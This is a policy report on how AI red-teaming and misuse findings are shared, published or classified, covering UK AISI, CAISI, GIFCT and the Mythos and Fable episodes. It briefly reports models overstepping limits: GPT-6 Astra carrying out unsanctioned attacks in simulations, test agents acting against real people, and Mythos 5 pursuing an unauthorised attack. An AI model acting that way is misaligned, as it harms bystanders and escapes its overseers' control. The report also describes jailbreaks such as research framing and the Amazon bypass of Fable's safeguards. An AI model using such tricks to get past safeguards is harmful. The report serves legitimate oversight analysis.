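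The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* calls the public text of the July pilot the redacted version, which implies that a fuller one exists, but doesn't identify anyone who received it. The public text did include a weakness that developers could work on. When testers described requests as research, without changing their technical content, models complied with 42 percent of them, up from 17 percent. Publishing this was reasonable, since posing as a researcher would occur to almost anyone. The exact wordings that worked best belong in the fuller version, and the public report could have identified that version's readers by type, such as "the developers of the tested models and two governments".

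### Sharing among developers

A company that receives a private report of a jailbreak has no obvious reason to warn its rivals, whose chatbots may share the weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial with novices, tried to change this in March 2025. It announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

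The agreement settles in advance who receives the information and on what terms, so a safety engineer can warn a competitor without first negotiating a contract. This saves time when a jailbreak is spreading. Companies also have a good reason to take part, since a firm that warns others may soon need a warning itself.

The agreement's coverage has gaps. xAI, the developer of Grok, wasn't a member when the Forum announced the agreement, although Grok was one of the four chatbots GAO later tested. Most of the developers in Tech Against Terrorism's ranking weren't members either. Outside testers aren't parties to the agreement, so they have to rely on whichever company they tell to inform the others. The Forum has also concentrated on CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A general jailbreak should qualify for sharing because it would work for those subjects too, but it is less clear that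 members would share a finding about, say, vehicle attacks.

Nor can outsiders tell how much the companies actually share. An agreement that produced 200 warnings a year and one that produced none would look alike from outside. The Forum could publish the number of warnings each year, with the median time between a warning and a repair, and reveal nothing about the weaknesses themselves. (Agreements between developers and government testers are a separate channel.)

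### Heath's proposal

Heath, whose comparison of system cards found little about terrorism, recommends a broader approach, with regular red-teaming by experts from inside and outside the companies. This could lead to public evaluations, which would make the work more transparent and establish terrorism as a priority, and private ones, which would protect findings critical to national security. He names three bodies that might help run the exercises: UK AISI, Tech Against Terrorism and a working group of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit led by technology companies.

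Heath's second recommendation is a permanent system for sharing information about how terrorists use AI. He would model it on the information sharing and analysis centres that companies in industries such as banking use to warn one another of attacks. Online platforms, AI developers and governments would report what they had seen, and analysts would check and combine the reports and send the results back to those who could act on them. Heath suggests making the system part of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT).

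Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert who has proposed a similar centre, said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* that critical information is scattered across intelligence agencies, technology companies and independent researchers. GIFCT would start with an advantage because it already runs a system for sharing information among its more than 30 member platforms. GIFCT (2025) describes regular sessions in which its staff and members' safety teams discussed new ways to share.

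A private evaluation of the GAO test would have given Anthropic what it asked for if the tested companies could read it. In his short article, Heath doesn't say whether they could, who would decide what goes into the private version, what readers would have to sign, or when the secrecy would end. The US government had left much the same questions unsettled when its advisory board recommended redacting the H5N1 papers. The IBBIS arrangement suggests that these problems can be solved, but someone would have to solve them before the first exercise produced anything sensitive.

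GIFCT's existing system is of limited use as a model for sharing warnings about jailbreaks. It relies on hashes, which Saltman and Gilmour (2025), in a GIFCT policy brief, describe as unique strings of characters that correspond to a particular piece of media. A platform that finds a terrorist video can share its hash so that other platforms can recognise copies without receiving the video. Heath wants to extend the sharing to jailbreak patterns and signs of misuse. But a hash of a jailbreak prompt would be nearly useless, because an attacker can change a few words and produce a different hash. A useful warning has to explain how the jailbreak works, which also shows every recipient how to use it.

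The number of recipients therefore matters much more for jailbreaks than for hashes. Suppose each organisation that receives a jailbreak has a 1 percent chance of leaking it before the affected companies have repaired their models. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak among n organisations is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each recipient independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking a jailbreak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 percent for the six companies that signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and about 26 percent for 30 organisations. The 1 percent is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, but sending every jailbreak to every member of GIFCT would clearly be riskier than choosing recipients case by case. Many GIFCT members run social networks or other platforms and couldn't repair a chatbot anyway.

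Technology companies lead GIFCT, Heath's choice of host, so they would have influence over a body that holds unflattering findings about their products. This is tolerable for a pipeline that passes warnings between companies, but less so for the private evaluations. For those, UK AISI would be more independent of the companies, or at least have no members to keep happy. GIFCT's academic arm also published Heath's article, though the article carries a note that the views are his own.

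The host could avoid much of the risk of leaks by sending the details of each jailbreak only to the companies whose models it works on. To identify them, the host would try the jailbreak on every member's model, with the member's permission. If it worked on 4 of 30 models, the other 26 companies would learn only that their models had resisted it. On the same invented assumption, the chance that at least one recipient would leak it would fall from 26 percent to about 4 percent.

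## What do government testing institutes make public?

UK AISI, one of the bodies Heath suggested for running private evaluations, already has many unpublished results. In December 2025, it wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that over two years of testing it had shared results mostly within government and with AI companies. *AI Security Institute* (2025), a UK government factsheet from the same day, also lists national security partners and international counterparts as recipients. CAISI, the American institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but its public reports cover far fewer.

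### How the institutes obtain models

Companies submit models to both institutes voluntarily. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and leading AI companies recognised that working together on tests was important. AISI's policy *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) explains that the institute chooses models by their estimated risk, which it judges partly by the computing power used to train them and how accessible they will be. AISI sends its test questions to a model on the company's servers, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from those on the public version.

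Companies can decline to give government institutes access to a model before release. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report. AISI had helped test Anthropic's earlier models before release, and similar American organisations reportedly did get access to this one. Anthropic's reasons are unknown. The minister Kanishka Narayan had said in evidence to Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, but Britain hadn't announced any compulsory testing.

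This arrangement gives an institute a reason to be cautious about publishing, because a company that dislikes a report may not share its next model. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a report for this reason, but readers can't rule it out.

In the United States, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They build on August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Separately, a June 2026 executive order directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of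 cyber capabilities.

Other agencies can take part through a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. Its members include the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, and the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The article describes TRAINS as the group that will evaluate the models, while NIST says only that evaluators from across government "may participate" and give feedback through TRAINS. The difference matters for publication because, if a defence agency runs part of a test, its secrecy rules may apply to the results in addition to CAISI's rules.

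### Who approves publication?

The US administration didn't disclose the details of its agreements with the companies, so outsiders don't know whether a company may read a draft report, delay it or block it. NIST also didn't promise in its announcement to publish results. CAISI could publish the confidentiality clauses without revealing anything about a model.

Under its published policy, AISI aims to release "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. Its statement on publication doesn't specify who decides what to publish or whether the developer sees the text before publication.

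Some restrictions protect the public, such as those on publishing a recipe for a weapon, while those on proprietary information mainly protect a company. A reader who sees only that something is missing can't tell why it was withheld. AISI could mark each omission "security" or "commercial" at almost no risk.

Ministers have treated even the existence of a test as sensitive. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied in writing that the government gives no running commentary on which models it tests, "due to commercial and security sensitivities". But in September, when ITPro asked about the missing Mythos 5.1 test, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Since the spokesperson disclosed the same kind of fact that Narayan had withheld, naming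 a tested model can't be dangerous in itself.

The Cabinet Office answered because AISI is now part of it, as AISI's *AI Security Institute* confirms. The institute was previously part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It describes itself as an independent evaluator, and it is independent of the companies, but not of ministers.

### From pseudonyms to named models

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. It had tested five models, which it identified by colour instead of name. The most capable of them solved more than half of a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students, but the models struggled with university-level ones. AISI (2024) also ran private puzzles and got similar results, which suggested that the models hadn't simply seen the answers in training.

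Readers could judge AISI's method fairly well, but not the products, because AISI gave the models pseudonyms. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that people were soon guessing which models had been tested. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes the models as publicly available, so the pseudonyms weren't protecting an unreleased product.

AISI soon began naming models. With CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, it published reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. The second report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), is more than 30 pages long and describes each institute's methods separately, with some results for individual tasks. But AISI tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, so most of them got no named report.

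A year later, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* again left out names, combining results from more than 30 models without labelling any model or company. AISI says it wanted to show trends rather than compare products. This helps a legislator who wants to know how fast the risks are growing, but it is much less useful to a buyer, such as a hospital, choosing between systems. For example, AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological misuse requests on one system, and over seven hours on another released six months later, but the report doesn't identify either system.

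In 2026, AISI published accounts of the cyber capabilities of named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations, and it later analysed why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack. The institute can evidently publish findings that embarrass a developer or the institute itself.

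### Chemical and biological results

AISI publishes less about chemistry and biology. From 2025 to late October 2026, no title in its list of posts announced a chemical or biological evaluation of a single named chatbot. In its May 2025 research agenda, AISI declined to cover the details of its work on "Dual-use Science", meaning research that could be used for good or harm.

Most of the public numbers come from the trends report. AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. The best models beat the experts by up to 60 percent, and by almost 90 percent on questions about troubleshooting failed experiments. These differences are relative, so in biology, 60 percent above 38 percent is a score of about 61 percent. Biology experts scored 44 percent on the troubleshooting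 questions, so the best score there works out to about 84 percent.

The report also has an uplift result. Non-experts who used AI to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with a group using only the internet. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9 (assuming AISI used the usual level), so there was very probably some benefit. But AISI gives neither the size of the groups nor their success rates, and without those rates nobody can work out U, the uplift ratio used by Vaccaro and colleagues:

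| Success with the internet only (invented) | Success with AI, at 4.7 times the odds | U |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

AISI is vaguer still about its laboratory results. It reports that novices "can succeed" at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But the keenest participants may have both used the model more and worked harder, which could explain the link. Hong and colleagues published the success rates of both groups in their study and found no clear benefit from AI on their main measure. AISI says it aims to release more of its results.

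AISI says it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. That explains why it withholds questions and methods, but not why it is more open about cyber tests than biological ones. It doesn't seem to have published a reason for the difference. A likely reason is that cyber testers can attack a simulated network whose secrets are useless elsewhere, and software makers can repair real flaws, while nobody can repair weaknesses in the human immune system in the same way.

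This is a good reason to hide dangerous answers, but a weaker one for hiding which model got which score. OpenAI published Astra's virology scores in its system card. AISI and its American partner also published biological results for a named model in 2024. According to *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, the two institutes' report found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with suitable software tools, matched and sometimes beat experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Public jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. AISI may reasonably have become more careful because models are more capable now, but commercial sensitivity could equally explain the missing names.

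Developers publish some information instead. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described how the two institutes had helped them strengthen their safeguards. These accounts are useful, but a company that publishes an institute's findings about its product can choose the ones it likes.

### The Kimi K3 evaluation

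Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's parameters by 27 July. The institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' notice before the planned date. The evaluation covers only cyberattacks.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each about a known weakness in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The benchmark measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

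| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | No figure in the text |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | No figure in the text | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | No figure in the text | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly less capable than the leading models, and the table supports them. However, the average of 17 steps makes the model look safer than the single complete attack does. If the average covers all ten attempts, the other nine reached only about step 15:

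(10 × 17 − 32) ÷ 9 ≈ 15.3

An attacker may need to succeed only once. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about a 90 percent chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts. But a real company might well notice the failures. The institutes point out that their network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Ten attempts are also too few to give a precise rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for Kimi K3's success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 percent. Its score of 0 out of 41 on code execution is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent on similar tasks.

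The institutes switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the most the models could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The results therefore show which models are more capable, but not which would be more useful to a criminal, who might prefer a weaker model that cooperates to a stronger one that refuses. Judging usefulness would also require scores for the American models with their safeguards on, which the institutes don't report.

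The testers disclose some other gaps. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they ran only some of their cyber tests and based the model's overall capability estimate on ExploitBench alone. They therefore gave that estimate a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. The text doesn't name the "most cyber-capable U.S. models" or give a refusal rate for Kimi K3.

The largest omission is chemistry and biology. For an open-weight model, a warning is most valuable before release. The institutes may have run chemistry and biology tests privately, but they don't mention any or explain their absence. By the time they updated the page on 12 August, they could probably have run the model on their own machines. The updated text still describes only the original cyber tests and doesn't list what changed.

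Outsiders can check part of the work because ExploitBench is public, and anyone with Kimi K3's parameters and enough computing power can test the model on it.

### Does CAISI publish more about Chinese models?

CAISI seems to have recently published more about its tests of Chinese models than of American ones. Besides the Kimi K3 results, it has published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, with other systems. The comparison used nine public benchmarks, in subjects from cybersecurity to mathematics, and one internal test. For the American models that companies submitted under the 2026 agreements, NIST's May announcement gave only a count of evaluations, and that count also includes earlier work.

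The 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are evidence against a fixed rule. American developers supplied both models before release, and the institutes published detailed results under the models' names. An agreement with a developer can evidently allow a public report.

Access may explain much of the recent difference. CAISI can test a model that anyone can use without the company's permission and without learning trade secrets. Politics may matter too. According to NIST, the agreements are partly meant to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", and American officials have an obvious interest in publicising the finding that Chinese models trail, though that doesn't make it wrong.

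CAISI can test the Chinese models in its reports without an agreement, so it is hard to tell whether access or nationality explains its decision to publish unflattering results about them. If CAISI tested an American open-weight model in the same way and published equally unflattering results, that would suggest access mattered more than nationality. AISI's reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show that a government institute can publish cyber results for named American closed models.

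### Terrorism as a category

Neither institute appears to publish tests of terrorist misuse as a separate category. AISI's 2024 policy limited its work on misuse to chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks. CAISI's work with TRAINS has the same focus. A terrorist could use a chemical weapon or attack a power grid through its computers, so these tests cover some terrorist methods. They don't cover most of what GAO's investigators asked for, such as a plan for a bombing.

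AISI has since extended its work to other crimes, so it can add categories when it wants to. It has published a method for measuring how much models help with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, and it has worked on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It may already test for terrorism in private, but its list of posts has no title on the subject.

### Freedom of information requests

Anyone can ask a British or American government body for its records, and the body must release them unless an exemption applies. There seems to be no published decision on a request for AISI's test results. The nearest British case is *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), decided by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles complaints about refused requests. The department, which used to run AISI, had received a request for information about the 2024 general election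 and withheld two parts of it on national security grounds. It released one part during the investigation, and the ICO did not uphold the complaint about the exemption.

Several exemptions could apply to a request for AI test results:

| Exemption | What it covers | Likely use for a test result |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 23 | Information from or about security bodies | Work involving an intelligence agency |
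| UK, section 24 | Information withheld to safeguard national security | Prompts, dangerous answers and jailbreaks |
| UK, section 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | A developer's technical secrets |
| UK, section 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Results that could damage a developer's business |
| US, exemption 1 | Properly classified information | Tests in classified environments |
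| US, exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government | A developer's technical secrets |
| US, exemption 5 | Internal advice and deliberation | Drafts and arguments about what to publish |

Under sections 24 and 43, British officials must weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. Section 23, which covers information that "relates to" a security body, requires no such weighing, and The National Archives notes that the ICO supports reading that phrase widely. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The more the centre contributes to a test, the more of the file the government can withhold without weighing the public interest.

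The confidentiality exemptions, section 41 and exemption 4, protect only information that the government obtained from someone else. A company's description of its filters would qualify, but a score that AISI or CAISI produced would be harder to withhold on these grounds unless it revealed something the company had supplied. To withhold such a score, the government might have to rely on another exemption, such as the one for national security.

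Both laws also generally require officials to release what remains after removing the exempt material. A request for an entire test report would probably fail or produce pages of redactions. A request for counts would be more promising, such as how many models an institute tested in a given year, how many reports it completed and how many people took part in each uplift study.

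## What happens when tests or findings are classified?

A request for test results may also fail because the results are classified, which may be the case for CAISI's tests in classified environments. When officials classify a finding, they also limit who can act on it, because the engineers who could fix the model may not be allowed to see it.

### Who may read a classified finding

US officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much its release could damage national security. A reader needs a clearance at the right level and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. An army officer with a Top Secret clearance, for example, can't read classified AI test results on the strength of the clearance alone.

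Officials can normally classify only information that the government produces, owns or controls. If a company finds on its own that its model gives good advice on making bombs, it can keep the finding private, but the finding isn't classified. If a government agency discovers the same thing, officials may classify it.

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advise developers to consider getting security clearances for staff who will handle classified evaluations. A developer with no cleared staff learns only what officials include in an unclassified version. Clearances are of limited help, though, because a cleared employee who learns exactly how a model failed can't tell uncleared colleagues. US agencies also rarely clear people who aren't citizens, so some of the best-placed engineers may never qualify.

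Intelligence agencies have long written less sensitive versions of classified reports. They sometimes print a summary below a "tear line" in the report, leaving out how the agency got the information. Suppose an informant reveals that a terrorist group gets a chatbot's help by presenting its requests as scenes for a film. The full report might name the group and describe the informant's access. The developer could receive one sentence: "Extremists are disguising requests for attack plans as film scripts." That gives its engineers enough information to test the trick and improve the filters.

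Even this sentence could endanger the informant. If only four people knew about the trick and the developer closed their accounts the next day, the group would suspect a leak. The agency might therefore ask the developer to strengthen the filter for all users and leave the accounts alone for a while. Or it might make the warning vaguer, which protects the informant better but gives the engineers less information.

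### Nuclear weapons

Information about nuclear weapons is an exception to the rule that officials can classify only the government's own information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects "Restricted Data", which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, so it is often called "born secret".

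In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for about six months, until the government dropped the case because a newspaper had printed similar material. No appeals court decided whether the law can constitutionally restrict private work like Morland's. No court seems to have decided whether a chatbot's answer can be Restricted Data, either.

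Tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge are hard for a company to run alone, because its staff can't tell whether an answer is correct without asking someone who knows, and the reply may itself be secret. Suppose a model gives ten different answers to a design question and a cleared expert marks one as right. The marked list contains the secret, even though the model couldn't tell which answer was correct. A score of "one in ten" would reveal much less, so an agency might be able to release the total but not the marks.

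Anthropic has therefore relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. They began working together in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team. Much as with a tear-line report, the engineers could use the list without seeing the secrets behind it.

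Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The company couldn't share its users' conversations for testing, and the NNSA couldn't share classified material, so Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA examples. The NNSA then checked that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the 5.2 percent error figure as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, but later corrected this to harmful conversations missed.

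Anthropic didn't give the exact number of prompts, but readers can work out the mix. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the share of harmful prompts in the test, h, follows from the two error rates:

0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. If there were 400 prompts, about 108 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would have had about a one in three chance of flagging none of those 108. In real use, if one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful, more than nine in ten of that classifier's flags would be wrong.

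Anthropic found false alarms after it began running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

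All of these results concern a safeguard. Anthropic's announcement includes no finding from the year of red teaming, so the public can't tell whether Claude could have given useful help with a weapon. The NNSA may have a good reason to keep even reassuring findings secret. If it announced that three models were harmless and said nothing about a fourth, people would infer that the fourth was dangerous.

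### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems, has the final say on the threshold after consulting other officials. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director also decides if each model has reached it. Agencies are to share assessments with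 developers and researchers "as appropriate", so nobody outside government has a right to see one.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. The order counts these days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", although press reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the partners get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The public might therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days.

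Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model wouldn't become a covered frontier model by being very good at helping terrorists plan bombings.

### Mythos and the classified systems

Two conflicting accounts of a classified test soon became public. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours, and cited the head of the NSA as his source. Later that month, an anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, published by KIRO 7 as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. According to the official, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together, and Mythos had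 found certain vulnerabilities within hours, though that didn't mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

Finding a flaw in a system is much less serious than breaking into it. The official's version distinguishes the two more carefully, but readers cannot check either account because the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. Important facts are missing from both, such as how many systems the testers tried, whether Mythos started with access that an outside attacker would lack, and whether anyone has since fixed the flaws.

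The result also lacks a comparison with other models. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If an older model could have found the same vulnerabilities, the test is better evidence about the security of the government's computers than about Mythos's abilities. Once the flaws were repaired, the NSA could have published the number of serious flaws that each of several models had found. Foreign spies would learn little from a count of repaired flaws, although the NSA might not want to admit how many there had been.

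### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government didn't publish its order. The Commerce Department probably relied on a 2018 export control law, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* in the law and policy journal *Just Security*. The law lets the department privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence. The department regularly sends such letters to companies that export chips to China and doesn't make them public, so officials can evidently keep a decision secret without classifying it.

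The government told Anthropic little more than it told the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that officials had phoned the company earlier that day and given it 90 minutes to take the models down.

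The government explained its decisions publicly mainly when it lifted the controls on 30 June, and only in very general terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted on X that the decision followed an evaluation of "diversion risks", quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that goods reach people or uses the seller didn't intend. Bove (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Lutnick also wrote of two weeks' work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. According to DW, a letter seen by Reuters listed promises Anthropic had made, including one to look for and address security risks. These statements name a type of risk, but none describes a test, a result or a flaw.

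Most of the detail comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic hadn't mentioned this code in its statement of 12 June, which referred only to "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

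Anthropic reran the work on other models. Many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, at least eight including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Neither GAO's test nor the accounts of the classified one included this kind of comparison. If it is accurate, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. It doesn't rule out that the same technique could have got something worse out of Fable with more effort, though Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

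Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research. Anthropic had chosen to give her the report, but her opinion still lends the company's account some outside support. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new ones block the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but they also refuse more harmless coding requests.

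An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first, to make sure the government's own security was strong enough. That concern fits the classified test Warner described better than it fits the Amazon report. Perhaps officials were more worried about their own computers than about the jailbreak. There is no public evidence that the classified test led to the restrictions, but until the government gives its reasons, outsiders can't judge whether it had evidence beyond the Amazon report.

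Anthropic could investigate the report only because Amazon's researchers had written it outside the classified system. If the same finding had come from a classified test, Anthropic couldn't have shown it to Moussouris. Its engineers might have had to repair the model from a one-sentence summary, with no way to dispute it.

The episode also gives developers less reason to be reassured by the June order's ban on licensing. The ban covers only the order's own section on new models. The Commerce Department could still require a licence under export control law, which is separate, and it did so ten days after the order.

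### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August the White House held staff-level meetings about it with companies. Those present included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The AI Now Institute also names Google among the companies that would see the details. The White House did not plan to publish the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

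| Question | Public information | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| What does the benchmark measure? | Advanced cyber capabilities | The tasks and how officials score them |
| When is a model covered? | The NSA's director sets the threshold | The threshold |
| Who takes part? | Several companies attended the August meetings; OpenAI says it submitted GPT-6 Astra | A full list |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Developers and the government choose them together | Their names, and whether they include foreign governments |
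| What follows from a worrying result? | The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing | What officials ask the developer to do |

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out in September that the companies and the government don't have to publish the results of reviews, or even reveal that a review took place. The public knows about Astra's review because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it and called the process "productive". A company whose review went badly would have little reason to disclose it.

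Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

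For those seven pages, the government claimed exemption 1 (classified information), exemption 3 (information protected by another law) and exemption 5 (internal deliberation). The exemption 5 claim looks weak for a finished document, since that exemption mostly protects advice officials give before a decision. The exemption 1 claim is puzzling because, if the framework is classified, uncleared company staff shouldn't have been able to read it. Perhaps only part of it is classified, or the companies sent cleared staff or saw a different text. But if part of it is unclassified, the government needs another good reason to withhold that part, and it told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate out anything for release.

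There was still no public sign of the framework by early December. The administration has been more open about a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page list of voluntary commitments to internal controls and audits. After a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* includes no evidence for this assessment.

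### The argument over secrecy

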